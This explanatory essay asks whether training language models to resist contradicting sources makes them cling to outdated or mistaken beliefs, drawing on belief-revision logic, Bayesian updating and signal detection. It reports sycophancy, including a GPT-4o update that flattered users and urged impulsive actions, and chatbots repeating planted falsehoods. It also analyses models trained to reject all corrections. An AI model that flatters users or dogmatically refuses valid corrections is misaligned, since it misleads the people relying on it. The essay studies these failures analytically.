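# Does teaching language models to doubt their sources entrench outdated and mistaken beliefs?

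## Why models are taught to doubt sources, and what could go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. It draws on what it learned in training and on any text it receives with the question, such as a web page or a remark by the user. These sometimes conflict. Because web pages and users can be wrong, developers have good reason to train a model to keep a correct answer when it is contradicted. But some of what a model learned in training goes out of date, and some was wrong from the start. Training a model to resist false claims may also make it resist true ones, and researchers now measure both effects, sometimes in the same experiment.

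### What a model knows, and until when

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Facts that recur in the text are spread across many weights rather than stored in a list, and the finished model can name the capital of France without looking anything up. Stored knowledge, which research papers usually call "parametric knowledge", is what a model can answer from its weights alone, with no document to read. It is hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture by Augenstein (2025), explains that further training is expensive, and that editing the weights directly tends to alter other facts by accident and can erase rarely mentioned ones. It is also hard to find where to edit. Augenstein's group could remove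 most of the units where earlier researchers had located a model's knowledge, and the model's predictions barely changed.

A model's training data also stop at a certain date, called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, with a warning that the models may not know of later events. Anthropic gives June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model.

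Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, but none of the models above, including the Claude models, has this news in its weights. Without a search, any of them is likely to answer that the hypothesis is unproved. The proof is a post-cutoff fact, and the old answer is a stale belief, meaning stored knowledge that was true at the cutoff and has since become false.

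A model's "belief" here means the answer it gives and how stable that answer is when the question changes form, with no claim about an inner life. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counted an answer as a belief only if the model gave it under every rewording of the question and also rejected the contrary answer. A single yes-or-no question is not enough, because models tend to agree with whichever side the question asserts. A weaker model can fall far short of this strict standard. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small model, on 25 facts, pairing each with a matching falsehood in five different wordings. The model got 18 of the 25 wrong when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but only one to four wrong with each of the other wordings. It evidently had most of those facts in its weights, but whether it stated them depended on the wording.

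Developers make up for the cutoff by letting models search. In retrieval, software finds pages relevant to the user's question and passes the best-matching passages to the model, along with the question, before it answers. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) note in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have such search modes. They used the same method to build a set of test questions at Google Research. For most queries, they took the top ten Google results, cut the pages into overlapping stretches of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the most relevant ones.

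A model's context is everything it can read when it answers, including the user's messages and search results. Retrieval adds to the context but doesn't change the weights, so a model that reads about the Riemann proof in one conversation starts the next with the same outdated belief.

### Four ways to disagree with a document

A memory–document conflict occurs when a document in the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge. The memory and the document can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. Cattan and colleagues collected disagreements between web pages, and their examples also apply here if we suppose that one of the two claims comes from the model's memory instead of a page.

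Suppose a model has stored the correct start date for the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, 4 April 2017, but a page in its search results wrongly gives 30 May, the date the season ended. With the Riemann hypothesis, however, the model's stored answer is out of date, and a news report such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) is correct.

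A model's stored answer and the source it reads can both be wrong. Pages on the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they appeared. If the true figure is 38, a model that stored 35 and reads 37 has two wrong answers. The two can also seem to conflict when both are right. Search snippets on when Toyota "first came" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that the dates belong to different events in the company's history.

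A model that always trusted its memory would get *Prison Break* right and the Riemann hypothesis wrong, and one that always trusted the document would do the reverse. Neither rule would give the right marriage count, and on Toyota either would at worst leave the answer incomplete. Which rule is better therefore depends on how often each case comes up, and there is little evidence on that. In 458 queries, Cattan and colleagues' annotators found 62 where the pages disagreed because some were outdated, and only five that involved misinformation. The team warns that these proportions may not hold for searches in general, since many of the queries came from collections known for fast-changing answers. It plausibly attributes the low misinformation count to search engines ranking unreliable pages lower. The outdated pages don't show that a model should defer to documents, because a page may be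 older than the model's memory, in which case the model is right to keep its answer.

Stored knowledge can also be false from the start, for instance because the training text contained the wrong *Prison Break* date. Correcting a mistaken belief like this takes different evidence than correcting an outdated one. For outdated beliefs, the document's date matters a great deal, because a page from before the Riemann proof cannot correct a model that treats the hypothesis as open. A page of any age can correct a mistaken belief, so the date is little help in deciding whether to trust the page. Models do not seem to make much use of this difference. In tests that Augenstein describes, contradicting text changed answers about facts that never change more readily than answers about facts that change often, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want.

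### Reasons to train for resistance

Resistance training is any training that rewards a model for keeping its answer against a contradicting document or user. The first argument for it is that false text easily gets into search results. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes how Thomas Germain put a page on a personal website ranking technology journalists as competitive hot-dog eaters. He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked. Stored knowledge would not have helped, since no model had an answer of its own on the subject. The useful kind of resistance in this case is doubting a claim that has a single obscure source.

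Governments also plant text. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, the chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong. The shelling had happened only weeks before the test, so the chatbots almost certainly worked this out from what they retrieved, by preferring some sources to others.

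Claude's failed answers, the remaining quarter, cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. On a supposed mass petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, whereas NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim from a site in a network of 13 fake news outlets. An earlier NewsGuard report, covered in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), found that chatbots spread false claims at twice the rate of a year before. Over that year chatbots had gained web access, but they had also begun to decline fewer questions, so the increase cannot be attributed to search alone.

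A persuasive passage can also lead a model away from the answer it would otherwise give. Sun and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge regardless of the accompanying text. It gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported that answer, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for a different answer. Many of these questions have more than one defensible answer, so the drop measures the passage's influence on the model rather than factual errors.

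Users are the other source of false claims. Giving a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves is called sycophancy, and it persists in recent models. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often let a user's false statement pass even when they could identify it as false on a direct check. When they did correct it, they tended to mix the correction with agreement, so a reader could easily miss it. Models also pushed back less on a false statement credited to a textbook than on one credited to a friend.

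Training can easily make sycophancy worse, as OpenAI found in the spring of 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that on 24 and 25 April the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Among several changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated responses more likely, and people sometimes give high ratings to responses that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

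The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

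Most of this concerned tone and emotional support rather than matters of fact. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy in general. A model less inclined to please should be slower to adopt a user's false claims, though it may also be slower to adopt true ones.

### The worry

To work out which of the four cases it is in, a model has only the document and its own tendency to answer one way, which can be as strong for a stale belief as for a correct one. For example, a model with a June 2026 cutoff might come across a post offering a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, like one that appeared on the Lean community's forum in April 2025. Lean is a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof. The post described 17 modules that compiled in full with no gaps and invited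 others to try to break them, but the hypothesis stayed open for another nineteen months.

Alpöge's announcement also came as Lean code without an ordinary paper, and at 17 million lines it was far too long for anyone to read through. But the next day, according to Williams, independent mathematicians said that several proof-checking programs had verified all the steps. A model that looked for such outside confirmation could tell the two announcements apart, whereas one that had only learned to distrust claims of this sort would reject both and be wrong about Alpöge's.

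Suppose developers train a model on conflicts in which the document or the user is always wrong, and reward it whenever it keeps its answer. A model that refuses every correction would earn the same full reward as one that weighs the evidence each time, so the training would favor neither. If a tenth of the corrections were true and the model were rewarded for the right answer each time, refusing every correction would still earn 90% of the possible reward. The model could learn to discriminate only if something in the text, such as a date or a source, distinguished the true corrections from the false ones. Rewarding a model for resisting falsehoods may therefore teach it to refuse corrections in general. That would entrench its outdated or mistaken beliefs, even against evidence that should change them.

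Some evidence suggests that training models to resist false claims can also make them reject true ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced Tülu 3's denial that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod to about 250 training examples that rebutted false claims about inventions. In *Resist and Update* (2026), a model fine-tuned only to withstand pressure almost stopped responding to evidence. But some models resist false claims and are still more open to correction than others. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models on their answers to questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way least to false assertions and also accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well and accepted substantially more corrections.

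## Logical rules for revising a belief that new information contradicts

Whether a model refuses too many corrections depends on which corrections it should accept. Logicians have studied a simplified version of that question since the 1980s. They imagine a perfectly logical reasoner who learns something that contradicts what it believes and must revise its beliefs. The standard theory, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, comes from their 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, where a new provision can also contradict an old one.

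### Six postulates, and a choice they leave open

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes all of its own logical consequences. Nobody works out every consequence of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, last revised July 2026) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation that K contains what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has thought of it.

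Beliefs can change in three ways. Expansion, K+p, adds a sentence p and its consequences to the belief set K and removes nothing. If K already contains the negation of p (¬p), expansion produces a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic, so the agent would believe everything. Contraction, K÷p, removes p. Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes enough existing beliefs to keep the set consistent. An agent can revise by contracting by ¬p and then expanding by p.

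Six basic postulates govern revision. In the table, Cn(A) stands for everything that follows from A, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent believes p afterwards. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent adds only p and what follows from p together with the old beliefs. |
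| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p contradicts nothing in K, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, K∗p is consistent | Unless p contradicts itself, the new beliefs do not contradict one another. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |

When p conflicts with K, Success requires the agent to add p, and Consistency requires it to give up something in K. The postulates put few limits on what it gives up, as an example in *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) shows. An agent believes that John is a native of Portugal, that Pedro is a native of Massaguassú, and that the two men come from the same country. It follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. It can no longer hold all three original beliefs,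 but dropping any one of them restores consistency, and the postulates allow each choice. They even allow an agent to respond to any contradiction by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its consequences.

To narrow the choice, Gärdenfors proposed that an agent rank its beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and give up the lowest-ranked first. An agent should usually give up a single observation before a law of nature, which explains a great deal. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore respond differently to the same correction. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief about Ms Smith is independent of his belief about the party, but Bob expects her to vote for the subsidy only because he thinks she will vote as her party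 does. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it. By the same reasoning, two language models could give identical answers to every question about a subject and still respond differently to a correction, and no test of their knowledge beforehand would reveal the difference.

In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern object to the theory's starting point. If the outcome of revision depends on how strongly the agent holds each belief, the belief set K leaves out information that revision needs. The ranking of beliefs by strength may also change when the agent learns something, so the agent cannot simply apply the same revision rule to the next correction.

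### Must the agent accept what it is told?

Success is the most controversial of the six postulates. It requires the agent to believe p, whatever its content or source. If every sentence on a web page counted as new information in the AGM sense, a model that read Thomas Germain's page would have to believe that he is a hot-dog-eating champion.

Friedman and Halpern think the postulate makes sense only if p stands for something the agent has already decided to accept. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a textbook and a much lighter novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She will probably not abandon her theory after one trial, although repeated trials may persuade her. On this reading, AGM is a theory of what to do after accepting a claim. For a model reading a document that contradicts its beliefs, most of the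 difficulty lies in deciding whether to accept the document's claim.

One way to keep Success is to change what counts as the input. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating an unreliable sensor's reading as certain but the state of the world it measures as uncertain. A model could likewise accept as certain that Germain's page ranks him first, and use its other beliefs about personal websites to judge whether the ranking is true. Ordinary AGM can't represent this step because, as Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, the revised set contains p and its consequences but no record that someone told the agent p.

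Other logicians drop Success and let the agent reject new information. In David Makinson's screened revision (1997), the agent has a core of beliefs that are immune to revision. If p is consistent with the core beliefs the agent currently holds, the agent revises K by p without removing any of them. Otherwise, K stays unchanged.

In credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa published in 2001, the agent revises normally by any sentence in a set of credible sentences and ignores all others. A weaker postulate, relative success, replaces the success postulate. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) explains that under relative success, the agent either comes to believe the new sentence or keeps its prior beliefs.

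### What a protected core can never learn

A model trained to override documents behaves like an agent with a protected core of beliefs, and the harm this does depends on the core's size. With an empty core, screened revision is ordinary AGM revision, and the agent accepts every consistent claim. If the core contains everything the agent believes, the agent accepts only claims that are consistent with those beliefs. It can still learn facts on subjects where it has no view, but it can never correct a mistaken belief. A language model like this could learn about a company founded after its training cutoff but would reject the news that an older company had changed its chief executive.

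Suppose the core contains just one outdated belief, that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The agent must reject the sentence "Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis" because it contradicts the core. Adding detail to the report cannot help. Under one postulate of credibility-limited revision, an agent that accepts a claim must also be willing to accept any more general claim that follows from it. So an agent that refuses to believe that anyone has proved the hypothesis must also refuse every report of who proved it, when, and which programs checked the proof. Repeating the report does not help either, because rejecting a claim leaves K unchanged and the agent treats the hundredth report the same way as the first.

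When a core belief is false, protecting it can also make the agent give up true beliefs outside the core, such as its trust in a reliable source that correctly reports otherwise. Suppose the core includes the false belief that there is no proof, and the agent also believes that Euronews would not report a proof unless there was one. The agent then learns that Euronews has reported one. The existence of the report doesn't contradict the core, so the agent accepts it. The three beliefs cannot all be true, and the agent may not give up the one in the core, so it has to give up its trust in Euronews. If it then reads the same news from another outlet it trusts, it has to stop trusting that outlet too.

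*On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) describes the limit in terms of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Every credibility-limited agent has a set of worlds it treats as credible, which always includes the worlds that fit its current beliefs. The agent can accept a sentence only if it is true in at least one world in the set. If the real world is outside the set, the agent can learn many individual truths but not the whole truth. However, the set depends on the agent's current state and can change when that state changes. The agent's limits can therefore loosen as evidence accumulates, which a fixed core does not allow.

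Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, add a middle level between accepting a claim and rejecting it. The agent accepts a highly credible claim and ignores one that isn't credible. If the claim falls between the two, the agent stops believing the opposite but doesn't adopt the claim, which amounts to suspending judgment. A model could do this by telling the user that the matter is in doubt. In selective revision, the agent accepts only part of what it hears. A model that read that Alpöge had found a correct proof could accept that he had announced a proof but wait for confirmation that it was correct.

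An agent can also apply a threshold for accepting new information without drawing up a list in advance. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), the agent looks for the best situation in which the new sentence is true, and keeps its old beliefs only if its ordering of situations provides no such best situation. Refusing the sentence then keeps the agent's beliefs consistent but violates Success, the postulate that new information must be accepted.

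Real models only loosely fit the idea of a core of beliefs that never give way. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 usually accepted a plausible passage that contradicted its beliefs. Resistance training could move a model toward the extreme that the logic describes, but experiments are needed to show how close a given model comes.

### Being wrong and being out of date

In the cases so far, the agent's belief was wrong from the start. The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished these from cases in which the belief was right but the world has since changed. They used "revision" only for correcting beliefs about an unchanged world, and "update" for bringing beliefs in line with a change in the world.

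The encyclopedia's example shows that the same sentence, "there is a book on the table", can lead to different conclusions. An agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that the object is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. This is called revision, because the agent has learned more about a situation that stayed the same. If someone instead tells it that a visitor has just put a book on the table, the change is called an update, and the agent should draw no conclusion about the magazine, which may have been there all along.

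A mistaken belief needs revision, whereas an outdated one needs update. For example, a model might have stored 35 as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage and then read a reliable page that gives 37. If 35 was wrong from the start, the model should doubt its list of countries and perhaps whatever else it learned from the same source. If 35 was right at the training cutoff, the list was right too, and two more countries have since recognised same-sex marriage. A model that confuses the two cases may discard correct knowledge along with incorrect, or keep a faulty list and add to it.

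Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching times to sentences, which removes much of the difficulty. The undated sentence "nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" became false in November 2026, but the news of Alpöge's proof does not contradict "nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis by June 2026", which is still true. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern show that a large part of the difference between revision and update disappears once every sentence includes the time at which it holds. They argue that revision works in a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence does not change. A model that stored its facts with dates could therefore keep them when false documents contradicted them and still accept later news, because most of that news would not conflict with anything in memory.

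According to Friedman and Halpern, update always explains an observation by a recent change in the world, and neither revision nor update in its standard form can handle irreversible changes, such as a death or a broken vase. Proving a theorem is similarly irreversible. A model that has read about Alpöge's proof may next retrieve an undated page that describes the hypothesis as still open. If it treated whatever it read last as the latest state of the world, it would go back to the outdated answer. To avoid this, it has to treat proofs as permanent and infer that the page is probably old.

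### The dogmatism puzzle

The postulates don't cover whether an agent should look at contrary evidence at all. In a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, the philosopher Saul Kripke gave an argument that seems to show it need not. Gilbert Harman published the argument the following year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* sets it out. If I know something is true, any evidence against it is evidence against a truth and is therefore misleading. I should disregard evidence I know to be misleading. So once I know something, I may disregard all future evidence against it.

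The entry uses a parked car to illustrate the problem. Suppose I know that my car is in the parking lot. It follows that if my reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like mine being towed away, his report is misleading. Doug then reports this, and I dismiss it. I can use the same reasoning to dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the empty space where I left the car. Each step looks valid, but no sensible person would reason this way.

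Harman replied to this argument that new evidence can destroy knowledge, even when the evidence turns out to be wrong. Before Doug speaks, I do know that any report of a towing would be misleading. After I hear him, I may no longer know that my car is in the lot, and if I don't, I no longer know that his report is misleading either.

The sentence "if I know that my car is there, any evidence against it is misleading" is trivially true, and I know it, but Roy Sorensen calls this knowledge useless. I can never use it to dismiss evidence that my car isn't there, because once I have that evidence, I no longer know that the car is there.

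Most epistemologists accepted Harman's reply, but it leaves some cases uncovered. Kripke observed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could act before the evidence arrives and avoid ever encountering it. The reply also doesn't cover weak evidence. If I know that a coin is fair, a short run of heads does not destroy that knowledge, but ignoring the run would still be dogmatic. In 2022, Rachel Fraser added a worry about circularity. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he left out oil drops whose values lay too far from what he thought plausible, and the remaining drops gave a more precise result. One defense of Millikan is that strong evidence may expose weak evidence as faulty, but an experimenter with a wrong value in mind could have discarded data in the same way.

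Bob Beddor answered Kripke's quick thinker in 2019. He relied on the statistician I. J. Good's result that gathering more evidence is the best policy as long as it takes almost no time, effort or money. Beddor argued that planning to ignore evidence is already irrational if ignoring it would be irrational when it arrived. His argument is much weaker when evidence takes substantial time, effort or money to gather or examine.

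Resistance training resembles the quick thinker's strategy in that developers decide how a model will treat contradictions before it has seen any of the documents it will meet in use. If the training teaches the model to disregard contradictions, the evidence cannot have the effect Harman described. The puzzle's argument is also weaker for a language model than for Kripke's dogmatist, because it assumes that what the agent knows will stay true. At a June 2026 cutoff, a model could know that the Riemann hypothesis was unproved, and any claim at that time that it had been proved was misleading, but the same claim in December is correct. Even perfect knowledge at the cutoff would not justify dismissing later evidence about things that can change.

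### A test on language models

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, adapted a task from psychology to test whether language models change a conclusion when new information calls for it. In their test, Belief-R, the model first reads two premises, for example that a student will study late in the library whenever she has an essay to finish, and that she has one now. It should conclude that she will study late. The researchers then add a third premise and ask again. If this premise adds a requirement, for instance that she will study late if the library stays open, most people withdraw the conclusion and answer that she may or may not study late. If it gives an alternative reason to study late, such as having textbooks to read, most people keep the conclusion.

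The team wrote the premises mainly with GPT-4 models, starting from a collection of everyday if-then knowledge. Five people answered each question, and the team kept only the questions on which at least four agreed. That left 1,074 questions where the model should change its conclusion and 670 where it shouldn't. The team tested about 30 models. Nearly all the larger ones handled the two-premise version well, but they rarely changed their conclusions when they should have.

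| Model, asked directly | Correct when it should change | Correct when it should keep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |

A model that never changed a correct conclusion would average 50%, and even GPT-4 Turbo, which had the best average of the large models, barely beat that. Wilie and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off, since those that were better at changing their conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them. Their figures suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. Telling Mixtral to plan before solving the problem raised its score to 44.0% on the questions that called for a change and to 53.1% on the others. The same instruction lowered both scores for Command R+, another large model.

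The low scores do not show that the models broke the AGM postulates. Taken literally, the premise about the library's opening hours contradicts nothing. She has an essay to finish, and if she has an essay to finish she will study late, so that conclusion still follows, and Vacuity and Closure require the agent to keep it. People withdraw it because they infer an unstated condition, that she cannot study in a closed library. Belief-R therefore measures whether a model infers this condition as people do, and some of the models' apparent failures to revise are correct in formal logic. The test also supplies all the premises, so it does not test what a model does when a document contradicts its stored knowledge. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

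### What the postulates leave out

In AGM, a sentence is either in K or not. The ranking of beliefs determines which to give up first, but it doesn't measure how much more firmly the agent holds one belief than another, or how much evidence it would take to make the two equally firm. Revision takes only K and p as inputs, so an agent ends up with the same beliefs whether it read p in an encyclopedia or on an anonymous forum.

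In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) examine a case by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which this omission leads to the wrong answer. Two coins lie in separate boxes. Alice reports that the first shows heads, and Bert reports that the second does. Two more reliable witnesses then contradict them, Carla reporting tails for the first coin and Dora tails for the second. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports heads for the first coin. The sensible conclusion is that the first coin shows heads and the second tails, since Elmer said nothing about the second coin and Dora is more reliable than Bert.

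A widely discussed extra postulate for repeated revisions gives a different result. Under this postulate, if new information contradicts what the agent learned just before, the agent should end up as if it had never learned the earlier information. The agent had accepted Carla's and Dora's reports together, as the single claim that both coins show tails. Elmer's report contradicts that claim, so the agent discards Dora's report along with Carla's mistaken one and goes back to believing that both coins show heads. A model would make the same mistake if it found one error in a document and then rejected an unrelated, correct statement in it.

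Pacuit and colleagues think the example shows careless use of the theory more than a flaw in it. The formal description omits the fact that the witnesses are independent, as well as how reliable each one is. When they add this information as probabilities and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the agent can keep Dora's report and reach the sensible answer.

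## How far one document should move a belief

Unlike the AGM postulates, Bayes' rule takes account of how firm a belief is and how reliable a source is. In its odds form, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. A document's likelihood ratio is the probability that the document would appear if its claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. A ratio of 18 multiplies the odds by 18, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

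Both probabilities depend on the source. A careful business newspaper covers most changes of leadership and rarely invents one, so its reports have a high ratio. A website that announced new chief executives at random would have a ratio of 1, even though some announcements would be true. Under this rule, an agent that changes its mind on good evidence has reasoned well even if the evidence later proves misleading. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge language models by the same standard in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*

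### A new chief executive

The numbers in this example are invented. At its training cutoff, a model assigns 95% probability to its belief about who runs a company. Such jobs change hands at a rate of 10% a year. Eighteen months later, the model finds a report that the company has a new chief executive. Such a report appears with probability 0.9 if there is a new chief executive and 0.05 if there isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 18.

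Before weighing the report, the model should allow for the time that has passed. The chance that a chief keeps the post for 18 months is 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85. Multiplying by the original 0.95 gives about 0.81, which leaves a 19% chance of a new chief, or odds of about 0.23. The report raises those odds to 4.2, a probability of about 81%, so the model should give the new name.

If the model had left its old belief at 95%, the same report would have raised the probability of a new chief to only 49%, and the model would still have given the old name. Its answer would have been outdated because it treated an 18-month-old belief as current, even though it judged the source correctly.

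A model can also go wrong by misjudging the source. Suppose it has learned to distrust reports and assumes that a false one appears with probability 0.3 instead of 0.05. The likelihood ratio drops to 3, and even starting from the aged belief, the model arrives at only about a 41% probability of a new chief. That answer is right if the sources are that unreliable. Otherwise, the model keeps an outdated belief even though it was not overconfident in its memory. A model that is also overconfident in its memory arrives at 14%.

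A second, independent report would raise confidence in the new name from 81% to 99%, and the distrustful model's from 41% to 68%. This much distrust therefore delays the correction but doesn't prevent it, as long as the model doesn't lose further trust in the meantime. The reports must be independent because ten copies of one press release are barely stronger evidence than one. If the model searches and finds no report, its confidence in the old name should rise from 81% to about 98%, because a real change would probably have been reported.

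A model should lose confidence in some beliefs faster than in others. The year a company was founded does not change, so a model has no reason to become less sure of it over time. For a fact that does change, the model needs to know roughly how often it changes and what today's date is. A model that assumes today is its training cutoff date will not become less sure of any of its beliefs as time passes.

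### Doubting more without judging better

A judge who starts rejecting more false claims may have become better at telling true from false, or just harder to convince. Signal detection theory, first developed to study perception, separates these two changes. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* (Gawronski, Nahon and Ng) applies it to how people respond to true and false information. Discernment is how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, and the acceptance threshold is how much support the judge demands before believing any claim.

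A tester needs both true and false claims to measure discernment or the threshold for belief. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) count a hit when the judge believes a true claim and a false alarm when the judge believes a false one. The usual measure of discernment is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. The threshold, c, is minus the average of the two z values.

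Suppose a judge believes 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. After a course in skepticism, the judge believes 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The judge's threshold for belief has risen from −0.90 to −0.14, but discernment (d′) has risen only from 0.76 to 0.78, so the judge doubts more and is barely better at telling true claims from false ones. A developer who tested only false claims would see acceptance fall from 70% to 40% and might well conclude that the course had worked.

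Greater reluctance can even go with lower accuracy. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American partisans were much more reluctant to share political claims than to judge them true. Yet the partisans were about as likely to share a false claim as a true one, even though they distinguished the two quite well when judging truth.

People also tend to demand less support for claims that fit what they already believe, which psychologists call myside bias. Training a model to doubt only documents that contradict its memory could give it the same bias. An average over all documents might hide this, so testers have to measure the threshold separately for documents that agree with the model and documents that don't.

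### When refusing every correction pays

How high the threshold should be depends on how many of the claims are false. One extreme policy is to keep the stored answer whatever a document says, and the opposite is to always adopt the document's answer. Suppose a share q of contradicting documents are right, and the model's memory is right in the remaining cases. (Cases where both are wrong don't affect the comparison, because both policies fail.) The first policy errs on a share q of the documents and the second on 1 − q. If the two errors do equal harm, the first policy is better when most contradicting documents are false (q below one half).

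Let q be the share of documents contradicting a model's beliefs that are right. If believing a falsehood does harm F and rejecting a truth does harm T, rejecting all these documents is better than accepting them all when q is less than F/(F + T). If believing a falsehood is three times as harmful as rejecting a truth, the model should reject them all rather than accept them all when fewer than three-quarters are right.

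The same arithmetic applies to the judge who took the course in skepticism. That judge wrongly rejects 20 more of every 100 true claims and rightly rejects 30 more of every 100 false ones. If rejecting a true claim does as much harm as accepting a false one, the course helps only if more than 40% of the claims the judge sees are false.

Hubeny and colleagues say people's threshold is generally low because most of the information they encounter is true. But documents that contradict a well-informed reader are less reliable than documents in general. Consider 1,000 companies like the one in the example, all at the cutoff. The model has the wrong name for 50 of them, and the sources correctly report 45 of these changes. For the other 950, the sources report a nonexistent change 5% of the time, which produces about 48 false reports. So even with this low error rate, about half of the reports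 that contradict the model are false.

As the cutoff recedes, more of the stored names go out of date and the balance shifts.

| Time since cutoff | Contradicting reports that are right, with a false-report rate of 5% | The same, with a false-report rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% |
| 1 year | 75% | 34% |
| 18 months | 81% | 41% |
| 2 years | 84% | 47% |
| 3 years | 89% | 57% |

Refusing every correction stops being worthwhile about ten days after the cutoff with the better sources, and about two years and three months after it with the worse ones. If a developer measured the share of true corrections at release and set the model's resistance to match, that resistance would therefore become too strong as the model aged, even if the sources stayed the same. For facts that never change, the share does not shift with the model's age, and strong resistance can remain sensible indefinitely.

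### Rating a source by whether it agrees

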